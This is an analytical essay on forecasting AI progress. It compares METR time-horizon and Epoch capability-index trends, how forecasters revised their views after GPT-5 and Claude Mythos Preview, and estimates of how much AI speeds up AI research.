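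Commenters disagreed more about the claim that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long because some tasks are far harder than others of the same length. The METR employee replied that METR's method already partly allows for this. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The dispute matters a lot to someone deciding what to delegate to a model today. It matters less to a forecaster, because in the author's tables changing the definition moves the 125-year date by 10 to 20 months, while changing the curve can move it by three years or more.

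Later results haven't settled which curve is right. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. If horizons doubled every 4.3 months from there, GPT-6 Astra would have had a horizon of about 22 hours when it was released in September 2026. Its reported horizon was about a working week, which is 0.9 doublings higher. That difference is about one standard error for a single model, and METR had changed its tasks between the two measurements.

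### Past acceleration and continuing acceleration

Epoch AI's data clearly show one kind of acceleration, though they can miss another. They include ten record-setting models without reasoning and thirteen with it, up to September 2026. Least-squares fits give slopes of 6.4 points a year for the first group and 14.2 for the second. The difference of 7.8 has a standard error of about 1.3, so it is almost six standard errors from zero. The change would be hard to dismiss even if shared errors and the choice of dividing line made the true uncertainty twice as large.

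Fitting a quadratic to the thirteen reasoning records is a simple way to test whether the slope kept rising after that. In the best fit, the slope rises from about 12 points a year in September 2024 to about 16 in June 2026, increasing by 2.6 points a year each year. The standard error of that increase is 2.5, and the 95% interval runs from −3 to 8. The slope could therefore be falling, constant, or rising fast enough to go from 14 to 22 points a year within a year.

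Acceleration is harder to measure than slope because it depends on small differences between the beginning, middle and end of the record. If n releases are evenly spread over T years and scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of s, the standard errors are approximately

slope: 3.5 × s / (T × √n)

yearly change in slope: 27 × s / (T² × √n)

Over less than two years, the second is several times larger than the first, but it falls with the square of the time covered. If records keep arriving at the same rate until March 2028, the time covered and the number of records will both have doubled. The standard error of the yearly change would then have dropped from 2.5 to about 0.4, which would make an increase of 2.6 unmistakable.

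This also explains why several of Epoch's curves performed nearly as well as the best one. Six months after the last record, the quadratic is only 2 points above the straight line, so a six-month test can barely distinguish them. After two years, the gap is 10 points, or almost nine months of progress. Epoch concluded that it couldn't determine a precise growth rate, which agrees with the reanalysis of METR's data.

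The records therefore support the claim that AI progress became faster in 2024 and stayed faster. The shortest takeoff forecasts depend on the further claim that progress gets faster every year, which needs other evidence. The records don't establish that the trend has been a straight line since 2024 either, because they are also consistent with a slope that has been rising by several points a year.

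### The autumn 2026 models as a test

In November, Bogaart and colleagues scored GPT-6 Astra at 169 and confirmed Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174, which was above the trend before Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra has since joined Fable 5.2 at the top of the index. Now that two companies have models at that level, a lucky score for one model is a less likely explanation for the above-trend result.

Fable 5.2's score is less surprising to someone who already thought the slope might be rising. The straight line through the thirteen records predicts a score of 167.9 at its release date, while the quadratic, which lets the slope change, predicts 169.6 with a standard error of about 2.2. The actual score is more than four standard errors above the straight-line prediction, using a narrow estimate that ignores errors in the scores, but only two above the quadratic prediction.

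Epoch changed its scoring method the same month, which could have made the new scores look better against the old trend. The switch moved scores by only about a point on average (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). If it had raised Fable 5.2's score by a point and left the older models' scores unchanged, correcting for that would reduce the residual from 6.1 to 5.1.

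A larger shift in the scores had begun before the switch. Lee reported 164 for Fable 5.1 and 166 for Astra. That put Astra less than a point above the trend line, which was at 165.3 for early September. By October 23, Mantell and Stewart were reporting 166 for Fable 5.1 and a higher score for Astra. Astra's November score was 169, almost 4 points above the same line. Epoch AI refits all the scores together, so some movement of this kind is normal.

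Epoch fixes only two scores, and the higher is GPT-5's, at 150. Every score above 150 therefore depends on how far the fitted scale stretches beyond that point. The autumn revisions increased Astra's distance from 150 by about 19% and Fable 5.1's by about 14%. If they stretched the whole upper part of the scale by similar amounts, the September trend line needs the same stretch, which would put Astra about 1 point above trend and Fable 5.2 about 3. But the revisions may have affected only new models with few results, in which case the trend line doesn't change and the full 6 points stand.

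How to interpret the autumn releases depends on whether Astra scored 166 or 169. Fable 5.2's score in November was 12 points above the trend line's value in June. That is a rate of 29 points a year, double the old slope. A model on that path would have scored 168.7 in early September. If Astra scored 169, it was almost exactly on the path, and the two releases together suggest that the slope rose in the summer. If it scored 166, it was an ordinary release on the old trend, and nearly all the extra progress came in the next two months, which looks more like a jump.

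Nearly perfect scores, such as the 98% OpenAI reported for Astra on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, add another source of error. Epoch's new method doesn't work with a score of 100%, so Epoch replaces it with 99.9%. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, a score of 99.9% by itself implies an ability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% implies only 22. The model's scores on other benchmarks bring the estimate down, and Epoch requires at least four scores between 10% and 90% before it includes a model. But the best models get perfect scores most often, so the arbitrary choice of 99.9% affects them most, as Tim H pointed out after Epoch switched methods.

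The ranking of the models is much more certain than their distance from the trend. Epoch gives Astra a 99% chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1 and a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2's 5-point lead over Astra probably also reflects a real difference in ability.

### What the next releases would show

The table shows where record-setting models should score on Epoch's November scale under four explanations for Fable 5.2. Each row assumes that one explanation accounts for the whole surprise and the September trend otherwise continues.

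| Explanation | February 2027 | May 2027 | November 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky score | 171 | 175 | 182 |
| One-off jump | 178 | 181 | 188 |
| Scale stretched above GPT-5 | 179 | 183 | 193 |
| Slope doubled in June 2026 | 181 | 188 | 203 |

If the score was luck, models on the old trend won't beat 174 until mid-April, so a winter without a new record would suggest that it was. The scores expected after a one-time jump and those expected from a doubled slope differ by less than 4 points in February, which is close to the noise in a single score, but by 7 in May and 15 in November. Two or three strong releases should distinguish the two. A backlog of delayed releases could also look like a few months of steep progress.

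A stretched scale is the hardest case to recognize from new releases, because its scores rise by about 19 points a year, which looks like a moderate acceleration. Older models' scores can help distinguish the two. A stretch large enough to explain all of Fable 5.2's surprise would raise GPT-5.5 Pro from its September score of 161.7 to almost 166, while a real acceleration should leave it about where it was. Whenever Epoch updates the index, forecasters can check for stretching by refitting the trend to the old models' new scores before comparing the latest release with it. The average change in November was small, so the new method is unlikely to have stretched the scale that much, though earlier revisions could still account for part of the surprise.

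Even if the slope turns out to have doubled, it will take longer to learn whether it is still rising, because the first year of data on a new slope is as little evidence about further acceleration as the first year after o1 was. A forecaster who expects AI research to be automated in 2027 can't wait that long. Direct measurements of how much AI speeds up research could provide an answer sooner.

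## Two releases and how forecasters responded: GPT-5 and Claude Mythos Preview

Forecasters can't postpone every revision until they have the years of data needed to tell a jump from an acceleration. Many people took GPT-5, which OpenAI released on August 7, 2025, as a sign that progress was slowing down. Many took Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, as a sign that it had sped up. In both cases, people recorded their expectations before the release and more models came out after it, so we can compare what people concluded with what the evidence supported at the time.

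### What forecasters expected of GPT-5

Shortly before GPT-5's release, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, published a forecast in *Should we update against seeing relatively fast AI progress in 2025* (Greenblatt, 2025). His median for GPT-5's time horizon on METR's tasks was 2 hours 45 minutes. He started from OpenAI's o3, which had come out about four months earlier with a horizon of about an hour and a half. The horizon had recently been doubling every four months, which implied 3 hours for GPT-5. He subtracted 15 minutes because of early reports about GPT-5, a disappointing result for Claude Opus 4, and doubts about METR's longer tasks. The first version of the post said 3.5 hours because he had mistakenly thought o3's horizon was two hours.

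Greenblatt wanted to know whether 2025 would be an unusually fast year. Companies still used little computing power for reinforcement learning, so a company that did much more of it on long software tasks might make a sudden leap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 had already fallen short of what this theory predicted. GPT-5 looked like a better test because it was arguably OpenAI's first major release since o3 and was rumored to focus more on practical software work.

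He also wrote down in advance what he would conclude. A horizon above 6 hours, two doublings beyond o3, would mean that software progress in 2025 had been fast and would probably stay fast. A result below trend would be strong evidence against the theory. He warned that a shortfall would be harder to notice than a leap, because METR can barely distinguish a 2-hour horizon from a 3-hour one.

Forecasters also predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified. One commenter worked out that a horizon of 2.75 hours corresponded to a score of 78–80%, but expected something in the low 80s. *AI 2027* predicted that AI agents would reach 85% by mid-2025. GPT-5 scored about 75%, below all of these forecasts.

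### An ordinary result

METR measured GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, a record at the time. The estimate rose to 2 hours 41 minutes when METR excluded spurious failures, which reflect faults in the test more than in the model. The table compares these figures with Greenblatt's forecast and with two steady trends that start from o3's measured horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes.

| | GPT-5's 50% time horizon |
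|---|---|
| Doubling every seven months from o3 | 2 h 14 min |
| Measured | 2 h 17 min |
| Measured, without spurious failures | 2 h 41 min |
| Greenblatt's median | 2 h 45 min |
| Doubling every four months from o3 | 2 h 55 min |
| Greenblatt's mark for "way above trend" | over 6 h |

METR's 95% interval ran from 1 hour to 4.5 hours, which covers every row except the last. Its width implies a standard deviation of about 0.55 doublings, which makes the measured score about 20 times as likely if GPT-5 was on the four-month trend as if its true horizon was 6 hours. The ratio falls to about 9 without the spurious failures, but either figure is good evidence that GPT-5 was not the leap Greenblatt had thought possible.

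The score gave anyone who was unsure before the release which trend was right almost no reason to favor either. It is only 1.2 times as probable on the seven-month trend as on the four-month one, and leaving out the spurious failures makes it slightly more probable on the four-month trend.

### Claims of a plateau

Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* collected the first reactions. François Fleuret of Meta declared a plateau, and the AI critic Gary Marcus wrote that the field had reached diminishing returns. The newsletter's author had called the release "surprisingly incremental", but decided within a day that this was too hasty.

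The change of mind came from learning how OpenAI had built GPT-5. Rohan Pandey, who had worked on the model, said that GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each used about 100 times as much computing power for pretraining as their predecessors, and that GPT-5 had not. (Pretraining is the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.) The policy researcher Miles Brundage pointed out that many of the people who reacted gloomily had assumed the underlying model was much larger. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had aimed mainly for usefulness and a low price. A small improvement from a model that isn't much bigger is weak evidence of what a much bigger model would achieve.

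METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, called GPT-5 "somewhat above-trend", while Greenblatt had expected it to be slightly below trend, and it was a little lower still. They were probably using different trends. METR's long-run trend had a doubling time of about seven months. o3 was already above that trend, so GPT-5 could be above it too even if progress since o3 had been no faster than the trend. Greenblatt was comparing GPT-5 with the steeper trend of 2024 and 2025.

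In Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert described GPT-5 as a solid step along the trend. It ranked first on both LMArena and Artificial Analysis' index, but Lambert found the arguments for an exponential takeoff in ability "very strained" after its release. An on-trend score doesn't support that view by itself, because continued exponential growth would produce one too. His other reason was that companies were making models cheaper instead of much larger, which he took as a sign that they couldn't reach far stronger systems simply by scaling. This is better evidence than the score, but a company still waiting for the chips to train larger models might do the same thing as one that has given up on them.

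### Greenblatt lowers his forecast

Greenblatt announced his revision in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). At the start of the year, he had given about a 25% chance that AI would be able to fully automate AI research by the start of 2029, and about 50% by the start of 2033. He lowered these to 15% and 45%. These are timelines, so they don't show how fast he expected AI to improve once it could fully automate AI research.

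The first change lowers the odds from 1:3 to 3:17, which is right if the evidence is 1.9 times as probable in worlds where automation comes after 2029 as in worlds where it comes sooner. The change for 2033 implies a ratio of only 1.2. Greenblatt thought that steady progress had made the fastest paths less likely, but that it had also made AI less likely to hit a ceiling soon, which partly offset the effect on later dates.

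A reader of the Redwood Research post asked whether Greenblatt was overreacting to a single model. The reader suggested that OpenAI might have wanted only to match its competitors with the smallest model possible, or to avoid alarming the public while it developed better ones. Greenblatt replied that the update "isn't mostly from GPT-5". He said the release had prompted him to write up his views on the whole year, and he agreed that a different title might have been more accurate.

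His pre-release forecast supports this. It already listed the weak Claude results, the lack of any clear gain from larger pretraining runs, and the months without an OpenAI model much better than o3 at software. He had also worried that he was still relying on old conclusions and should already have moved further from short timelines.

Whether the size of his revision was reasonable depends on what he believed earlier. If he learned only that 2025 would not be an exceptionally fast year, his original 25% must have been a weighted average of 15% for an ordinary year and some higher figure for a fast one. If he had given a fast year a 20% chance, the higher figure would be 65%, which is reasonable. If he had given it less than about 12%, the higher figure would have to exceed 100%, which is impossible. So the revision makes sense only if he had taken the possibility of a fast year seriously,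 and he wrote in his earlier post that he did.

He forecast a doubling time of 170 days for the next two years, though he put it at about 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer record. He chose a slower pace than 2025's because he suspected that o3 had been a one-off bump. His conclusion about 2029 hardly depends on this choice. He thought research might start to speed up substantially once AI could do month-long tasks with 80% reliability, which was four years away at 170 days per doubling and would come in October 2028 at 135 days. He expected automating research engineering to take well over a year after that, and automating the rest of AI research to take a further three months to a year and a half.

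A better objection is that OpenAI may have limited GPT-5's size because of cost. Greenblatt recognized that GPT-5 probably didn't rest on a much better pretrained model, and took this as some evidence that OpenAI saw weak returns from pretraining. But OpenAI emphasized price, so it may instead have chosen a model it could afford to serve to hundreds of millions of people. If so, the lack of a leap in 2025 was weaker evidence about what a larger model could do, and he should have changed his forecast by somewhat less than ten points. Anyone could have made this objection in August, without knowing what came next.

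### The year after GPT-5

Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. At Greenblatt's 170 days per doubling, the leading horizon should have grown from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes to about 3 hours 35 minutes by then. METR measured 4 hours 49 minutes, which is 0.4 doublings above his path, or about half a standard deviation given the error on that measurement. Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with a horizon of about 12 hours, 1.3 doublings above the less than 5 hours expected on the same path. However, METR had changed its tasks in between, and its later checks mostly lowered the Opus 4.6 estimate.

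Greenblatt's reasoning about the two results resembled a repeated-release test. In a later Redwood Research post, he wrote that Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had clearly beaten his expectations, but that this alone was not much of an update because some models will be fairly large jumps. Opus 4.6 then beat his raised expectations. He had also seen AI complete software projects that would take a person months or years, and he now expected companies to scale up training substantially in 2026, probably mostly in pretraining.

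By March he put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at about 26%. He gave 30% for a weaker milestone, at which a company would do better to fire everyone working on AI research than to go back to the AI of 2020. The rise from 15% to 26% doubled the odds, which had roughly halved in August, so he was back at about his original estimate with the deadline over a year closer.

Neither revision was necessarily a mistake. The swings were modest, with squares adding up to about 0.022, compared with an uncertainty of 0.19 in a 25% forecast. Public opinion swung much further. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, recalls in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin) that GPT-5 was right on trend but people saw it as a flop. He had set out to explain why experts' timelines were getting longer, but the mood reversed as he finished the research. The programmer Andrej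 Karpathy dismissed AI agents as slop in October 2025, then wrote two months later that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

Some readers thought Greenblatt was now moving too far the other way. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's April update, one calculated that the latest trend put reliable month-long tasks only about six months earlier than Greenblatt's August post had, yet his median date for full automation had moved up by two years. Greenblatt replied that he now expected faster progress and that his views were not very stable. A commenter on the Redwood Research post argued that AI did well on the largest software projects partly because they are easy to split up and delegate. Such results are weaker evidence about research that a large team of people with little context could not do.

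### A bend in Anthropic's own trend

The audio version of the Redwood Research post is dated April 6, 2026. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview the next day and gave it only to selected partners, largely because it was so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities.

Anthropic had a policy reason to look for acceleration. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold at which AI speeds up AI progress enough to fit two years of progress into one. The company measures the overall rate of progress as a first check, because if progress hasn't sped up, AI can't have sped it up. Section 2.3.6 of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview introduced the measurement.

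Anthropic built its own version of Epoch's index, called the AECI, from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It warns that the scores aren't comparable with Epoch's public ones because few tests and models appear in both datasets. It then plotted the Anthropic models that had set a company record and fitted two straight lines that meet at a chosen date, the breakpoint. The slope ratio is the slope after the breakpoint divided by the slope before it. Anthropic tried a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios from 1.86 to about 4.3.

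Moving the breakpoint by one model accounts for that whole range. The slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year (a factor of 1.86) with the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 (a factor of 4.28) with the breakpoint at Opus 4.6.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the earlier models lie on a line that rises by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview lies 5.8 points above it. If the bend comes at Opus 4.6, the new line must rise the extra 5.8 points in 61 days, which takes another 35 points a year, for a ratio of 3.6. If the bend comes at Opus 4.5, the new line has 134 days to rise, but it should also pass close to Opus 4.6, which was still on the old trend. The best fit to both models adds only 12 points a year, for a ratio of 1.9. Mythos Preview is equally far above the old trend in both cases, and most of the difference between the ratios comes from how long the new line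 has to rise.

Because the two lines have to meet, even a one-off jump produces a steeper slope under this method, and the ratio grows as the breakpoint moves closer to the new model. So neither 1.86 nor 4.28 estimates how fast later models would improve. Anthropic wrote that it didn't know whether the trend would continue.

Anthropic also tested how fragile the result was by removing groups of benchmarks and models. It refitted the index as of each past release to check whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. The bend remained, but its size varied significantly. Anthropic was most worried about the choice of benchmarks, since few of its tests were hard enough for Mythos Preview. Its error bars come from refitting the index on random 80% samples of the benchmarks. They are probably too narrow, because for a simple average, such refits vary only half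 as much as the average would across fresh sets of tests.

### Claude Opus 4.7, nine days later

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on April 16. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported that, in Anthropic's own comparison, the model beat Opus 4.6 and rival models on several important benchmarks but trailed Mythos Preview. The Opus 4.7 system card compared both new models with a trend line through the eight record-setting Anthropic models up to Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line, equivalent to about five months of progress, while Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above it, equivalent to less than a month.

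If Anthropic's research as a whole had been moving twice as fast since Opus 4.5, Opus 4.7 should also have scored about 5 points above the trend line. With a measurement error of 2 points, its actual score is about nine times as probable if only Mythos Preview was above the trend as it would be if all the research had sped up. Opus 4.7's score is far more informative than a second look at Mythos Preview, because it tests a prediction on a different model.

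Opus 4.7 doesn't count in Anthropic's slope ratio, however, because it didn't set a record. In the simplified calculation, including it lowers one ratio from 3.6 to 2.3 and the other from 1.9 to 1.6. Anthropic's rule makes sense for tracking the company's best model, but it leaves out evidence about whether its research is speeding up in general.

The result can't show whether Mythos Preview would speed up research. Anthropic staff had been using an early version only since February 24, so they could have used it to help develop Opus 4.7 for at most seven weeks. Opus 4.7 might also have been trained on Mythos Preview's outputs, in which case its place on the line would hide a slowdown in the Opus models' own progress.

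### Human research or a larger model

Anthropic concluded that the bend did not come from AI doing research twice as fast, and gave four reasons. The most direct was that the people responsible for the gains said in interviews that they had made the advances without much help from the AI of the time. Second, any speed-up from AI before Mythos Preview could only have come from earlier, weaker models. Third, a gain in staff productivity produces a much smaller gain in overall progress, because experiments also need computing power. Fourth, when the company followed up on early reports of major research contributions by Mythos Preview, the contributions turned out to be smaller than reported. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified.

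The interviews are the most direct evidence about the cause, but outsiders can't check them. Anthropic said it could not publish the details because the advances were sensitive, though it gave external reviewers more information. The company also has an interest in staying below its own threshold. But it admitted that it was less confident in this conclusion than for any earlier model, and that its fourth reason was biased because it had followed up only positive claims.

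Many people outside Anthropic attributed the jump to the model's size. Wiblin reports a rumor that Mythos Preview has about five times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, as the Opus models. In their view, Anthropic trained a model of that size earlier than past trends suggested and got the improvement that a larger model normally brings. Mowshowitz argued in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that Opus 4.7 supports this view because it falls on the old trend line. Greenblatt had expected a pretraining scale-up with large returns before Anthropic announced the model, so the idea was not merely an explanation after the fact.

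Both accounts could be true, since training a much larger model well takes research. They differ somewhat in what they imply for smaller models, which should eventually benefit from a general improvement in methods but not from an advantage that comes from size. Opus 4.7 is slight evidence for the size account, but Anthropic may have trained that model before it could apply the new methods.

Even if the model's size caused the jump, it still matters for long-run forecasts. Wiblin expects companies to train a new largest model every year or two and to make a similar jump each time. A jump of 5.8 points every 18 months would add nearly 4 points a year to an underlying slope of 13.6 points a year. Forecasters would therefore underestimate progress if they dismissed each jump as a one-off or fitted a trend to a period without any jumps.

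### What Epoch measured

Epoch's public results came from different models and used different scales, so they can easily be misused to confirm or refute Anthropic's figure. The table shows the main measurements side by side.

| Model | Trend | Distance ahead of that trend |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic's models on the AECI | 5.8 points, about 5 months |
| Opus 4.7 | Anthropic's models on the AECI | 1.0 point, under 1 month |
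| Fable 5 | Record-setters from all companies on the ECI | 0.7 points, under 3 weeks |
| Mythos Preview | Leading models on Epoch's cybersecurity index | About 7 months |
| GPT-5.5 | Leading models on Epoch's cybersecurity index | About 3 months |

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. If the jump had lasted, Fable 5 should have been well above Anthropic's old trend line, but it was almost exactly on Epoch's trend line.

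Part of the explanation is that Epoch's trend line includes Anthropic's competitors. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7* gives that model an ECI of 157, one point above Anthropic's February model and three below a model that OpenAI released in March. The trend line was at about 157 in February and nearly 160 in mid-April. Anthropic was therefore slightly behind the general frontier before the jump and slightly ahead of it by June, so some of what looked like acceleration within the company was Anthropic catching up with its competitors.

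That still leaves a gap, because on Epoch's scale Anthropic gained only about 2 points on the trend between February and June. Epoch revised its scores between these readings, so the figure could be off by about a point. Anthropic's mostly internal benchmarks may also measure skills the company works on especially hard. Fable 5's safeguards, which pass requests about cybersecurity and biology to the weaker Opus 4.8, could have lowered its score too.

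The strongest outside evidence for a jump is in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit development, or turning a known weakness into a working attack. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The equivalent interval for GPT-5.5 was 1 to 5 months. The five-month general lead on Anthropic's index falls within the interval for Mythos Preview, so these figures don't establish that its lead was larger in cybersecurity than overall.

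Some people had called the model overhyped because GPT-5.5 matched it on several tests. Epoch AI attributed much of this to people confusing two versions of the model. Testers had run some benchmarks on an early version that was close to GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger one in April. Many of the first tests were also nearly saturated, so the difference became clear only on harder ones.

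Epoch was less sure about the model's ability to find vulnerabilities. Across 21 notable organizations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record rose to 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for them, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The increase therefore partly reflects spending, not just the model's ability. In the code of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

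### What later releases settled

Anthropic's next models were initially evidence that Mythos Preview was a one-off jump. Claude Opus 4.8, released on May 28, fell between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview in capability, according to its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). Mythos 5 followed on June 9 and was Anthropic's most capable model yet, but the *System Card* for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic, 2026) described Mythos 5's capabilities relevant to AI research as on the expected trend. In July, the *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic, 2026) said that the new model was no more capable overall than Fable 5.

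Wiblin concluded in early July that Mythos Preview had not begun a permanently faster rate of progress. He added that the conclusion rested on two data points two months apart, and that nobody should be shocked if the next release showed a speed-up. His caution was justified, because over two months a model on the old slope gains 2.3 points and one on a doubled slope gains only 4.7. If the measured gain has a standard error of 2 points, a gain of exactly 2.3 favors the old slope by a likelihood ratio of only 2. Someone who had thought the two slopes equally likely should then have put 67% on the old one.

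By November the largest estimate was clearly wrong as a description of continuing progress. At 67 points a year, scores would have risen by about 40 points between Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch's index had been rising at a similar rate to Anthropic's before the jump, but its record score rose by only about 12 points between late April and November. The lower estimate was much more accurate. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's scores were rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate, almost the same as the April estimate of 1.86. Much of this agreement is luck, since the April figure depended on one model and a choice of breakpoint, but people who had ruled out any lasting acceleration in July had revised their views too far.

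Later releases were evidence against the claims of a plateau that followed GPT-5. The time horizon had doubled again within four months. Epoch's index sets GPT-5 at 150, and the trend line through the first twelve record-setting reasoning models reaches 150.1 on GPT-5's release date, so GPT-5 was an average step in a fast trend. Mythos Preview then contradicted the idea that companies had stopped getting much from larger models. Greenblatt's more limited claim, that AI research was unlikely to be fully automated by 2029, will remain open until then.

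In both cases, people attributed results to the pace of research that may have mostly reflected a decision about how large a model to train. OpenAI chose a model that was cheap to serve, and Anthropic probably chose one that was unusually large. A forecaster who had considered size before looking at the scores would have expected less from GPT-5 and more from Mythos Preview, and would have revised less after each release. Companies rarely publish parameter counts, but a model's price and speed give some indication of its size.

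Neither score should have changed anyone's view of takeoff speed much. An ordinary release, or a jump that comes from a bigger training run, is almost as likely before a fast takeoff as before a slow one. Anthropic attributed the April jump to human research, while METR guessed in November that AI was causing most of the current acceleration. Both could be right about their own period, because the models that might have helped with research in early 2026 were much weaker than those in use by the autumn.

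## Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research

A benchmark score can rise because a company bought more computing power, found a better training method or got more research done with AI's help. Most arguments for a fast takeoff depend on AI's help, since it can grow as AI improves. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* describes economic models in which automating AI research compresses many years of progress into months. Research uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up research, is therefore more direct evidence about takeoff speed than a benchmark score. It is also much harder to measure, and estimates for Anthropic in the spring of 2026 ranged from about 1.5x to 4x.

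### From faster coding to faster progress

Better AI makes researchers more productive, which lets them build better AI sooner. The strength of this feedback loop depends on how much a gain in coding speed adds to overall progress. Overall progress speeds up by less than coding does, because coding is only part of research, research also needs experiments, and part of AI progress comes from training on more chips.

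To test an idea for training models, researchers usually have to train one, which takes scarce computing power. If AI lets them write code four times as fast, they can prepare four times as many experiments but won't have enough chips to run them all. The extra speed still helps, because they can spend the saved time choosing better experiments and catching mistakes before a run begins.

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt estimates that

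research speed = L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is how many times faster the staff work and C is how many times more computing power they have for experiments. Doubling both doubles the speed of research, but doubling L alone raises it by only 46%. Greenblatt also assumes that about two-thirds of AI progress comes from research and one-third from larger training runs, which faster staff wouldn't affect. If computing power stays the same, the speed of overall progress is then

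2/3 × L^0.55 + 1/3

For an L of 4, this gives about 1.75.

An L of 4 means that AI is as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Greenblatt calls this serial labor acceleration. It is much more useful than hiring four times as many people, and more useful than doing this week's particular tasks four times as fast.

### Randomized trials

The most rigorous way to measure uplift is to randomly allow AI on some tasks and forbid it on others. METR did this from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who chose the tasks from their own projects. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026), though the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster. The measured slowdown is out of date because it concerns models from around the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the 40-point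 gap between belief and measurement is still a good reason to give less weight to self-reported speedups.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time and the new recruits 4% less, though both intervals include no effect. METR thinks these figures probably underestimate the time saved, because the trial missed many of the people and tasks that benefit most from AI. Some developers refused to do half their work without AI, and METR was paying $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first trial. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

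One developer in the trial avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Suppose 100 hours of manual work include one such task, and AI saves 4% of the time on everything else. If the developer doesn't submit that task, the trial measures a saving of 4%, but the saving on all the work is 21%.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* adjusts for the tasks and developers missing from the trial, using values chosen to favor a large effect, and still finds a speed-up of only about 20%. Selection alone therefore probably doesn't explain the gap between the trial and surveys that report twofold or fourfold gains. However, the surveys cover later models, and maintaining open-source software differs from AI research.

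METR (2026) also tried a design that doesn't require anyone to give up AI. An AI judge read a month of coding transcripts from seven METR staff and estimated how long the work would have taken without AI. This method probably overstates uplift, because it leaves out tasks that people chose to do without AI.

### Surveys of staff

Surveys are cheap and can cover AI companies, but the answers depend heavily on the question. From February to April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much faster AI made their tasks and how much more valuable it made their work. The median answer for speed was 3x, and the medians for value were between 1.4x and 2x. People use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data. These tasks would take many hours without AI but add little value, so the value estimates are closer to research uplift.

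Even the value figures may be too high. Respondents recalled that in March 2025 AI had multiplied the value of their work by about 1.3, but METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown at that time. METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its technical staff estimated they were about four times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview as they would be without AI. The figure was the geometric mean from an informal, opt-in Slack poll with 130 responses. Anthropic later warned that quick answers to such a question were unlikely to be reliable, especially since many employees had moved to different kinds of work as the models improved. Enthusiasts may also have been more likely to respond. Respondents had to choose from fixed options, and the question used a gain of 1.25 as an example, which could have pulled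 answers down.

In a separate Anthropic survey of 18 people, only one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Both results could be accurate if AI did most of the routine work but still needed close supervision. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the survey's size and wording.

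### Counting code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026), writing as an individual METR researcher, tried to work out how large the true gain was. In the simplest version of the calculation, a researcher's output rises by

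M^β

where M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With an M of 8 and a β of one half, the gain is 2.8.

Kwa then varied how easily extra code can substitute for other research work, and the total gain stayed nearly the same. If code substitutes poorly, an eightfold increase in code means coding became enormously faster and researchers moved most of their time to other work. A smaller gain in coding speed can produce the same increase if code substitutes well, because researchers then spend more of their time coding.

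| Extra code substitutes for other work | Coding speed-up | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in research output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| Moderately | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| Well | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |

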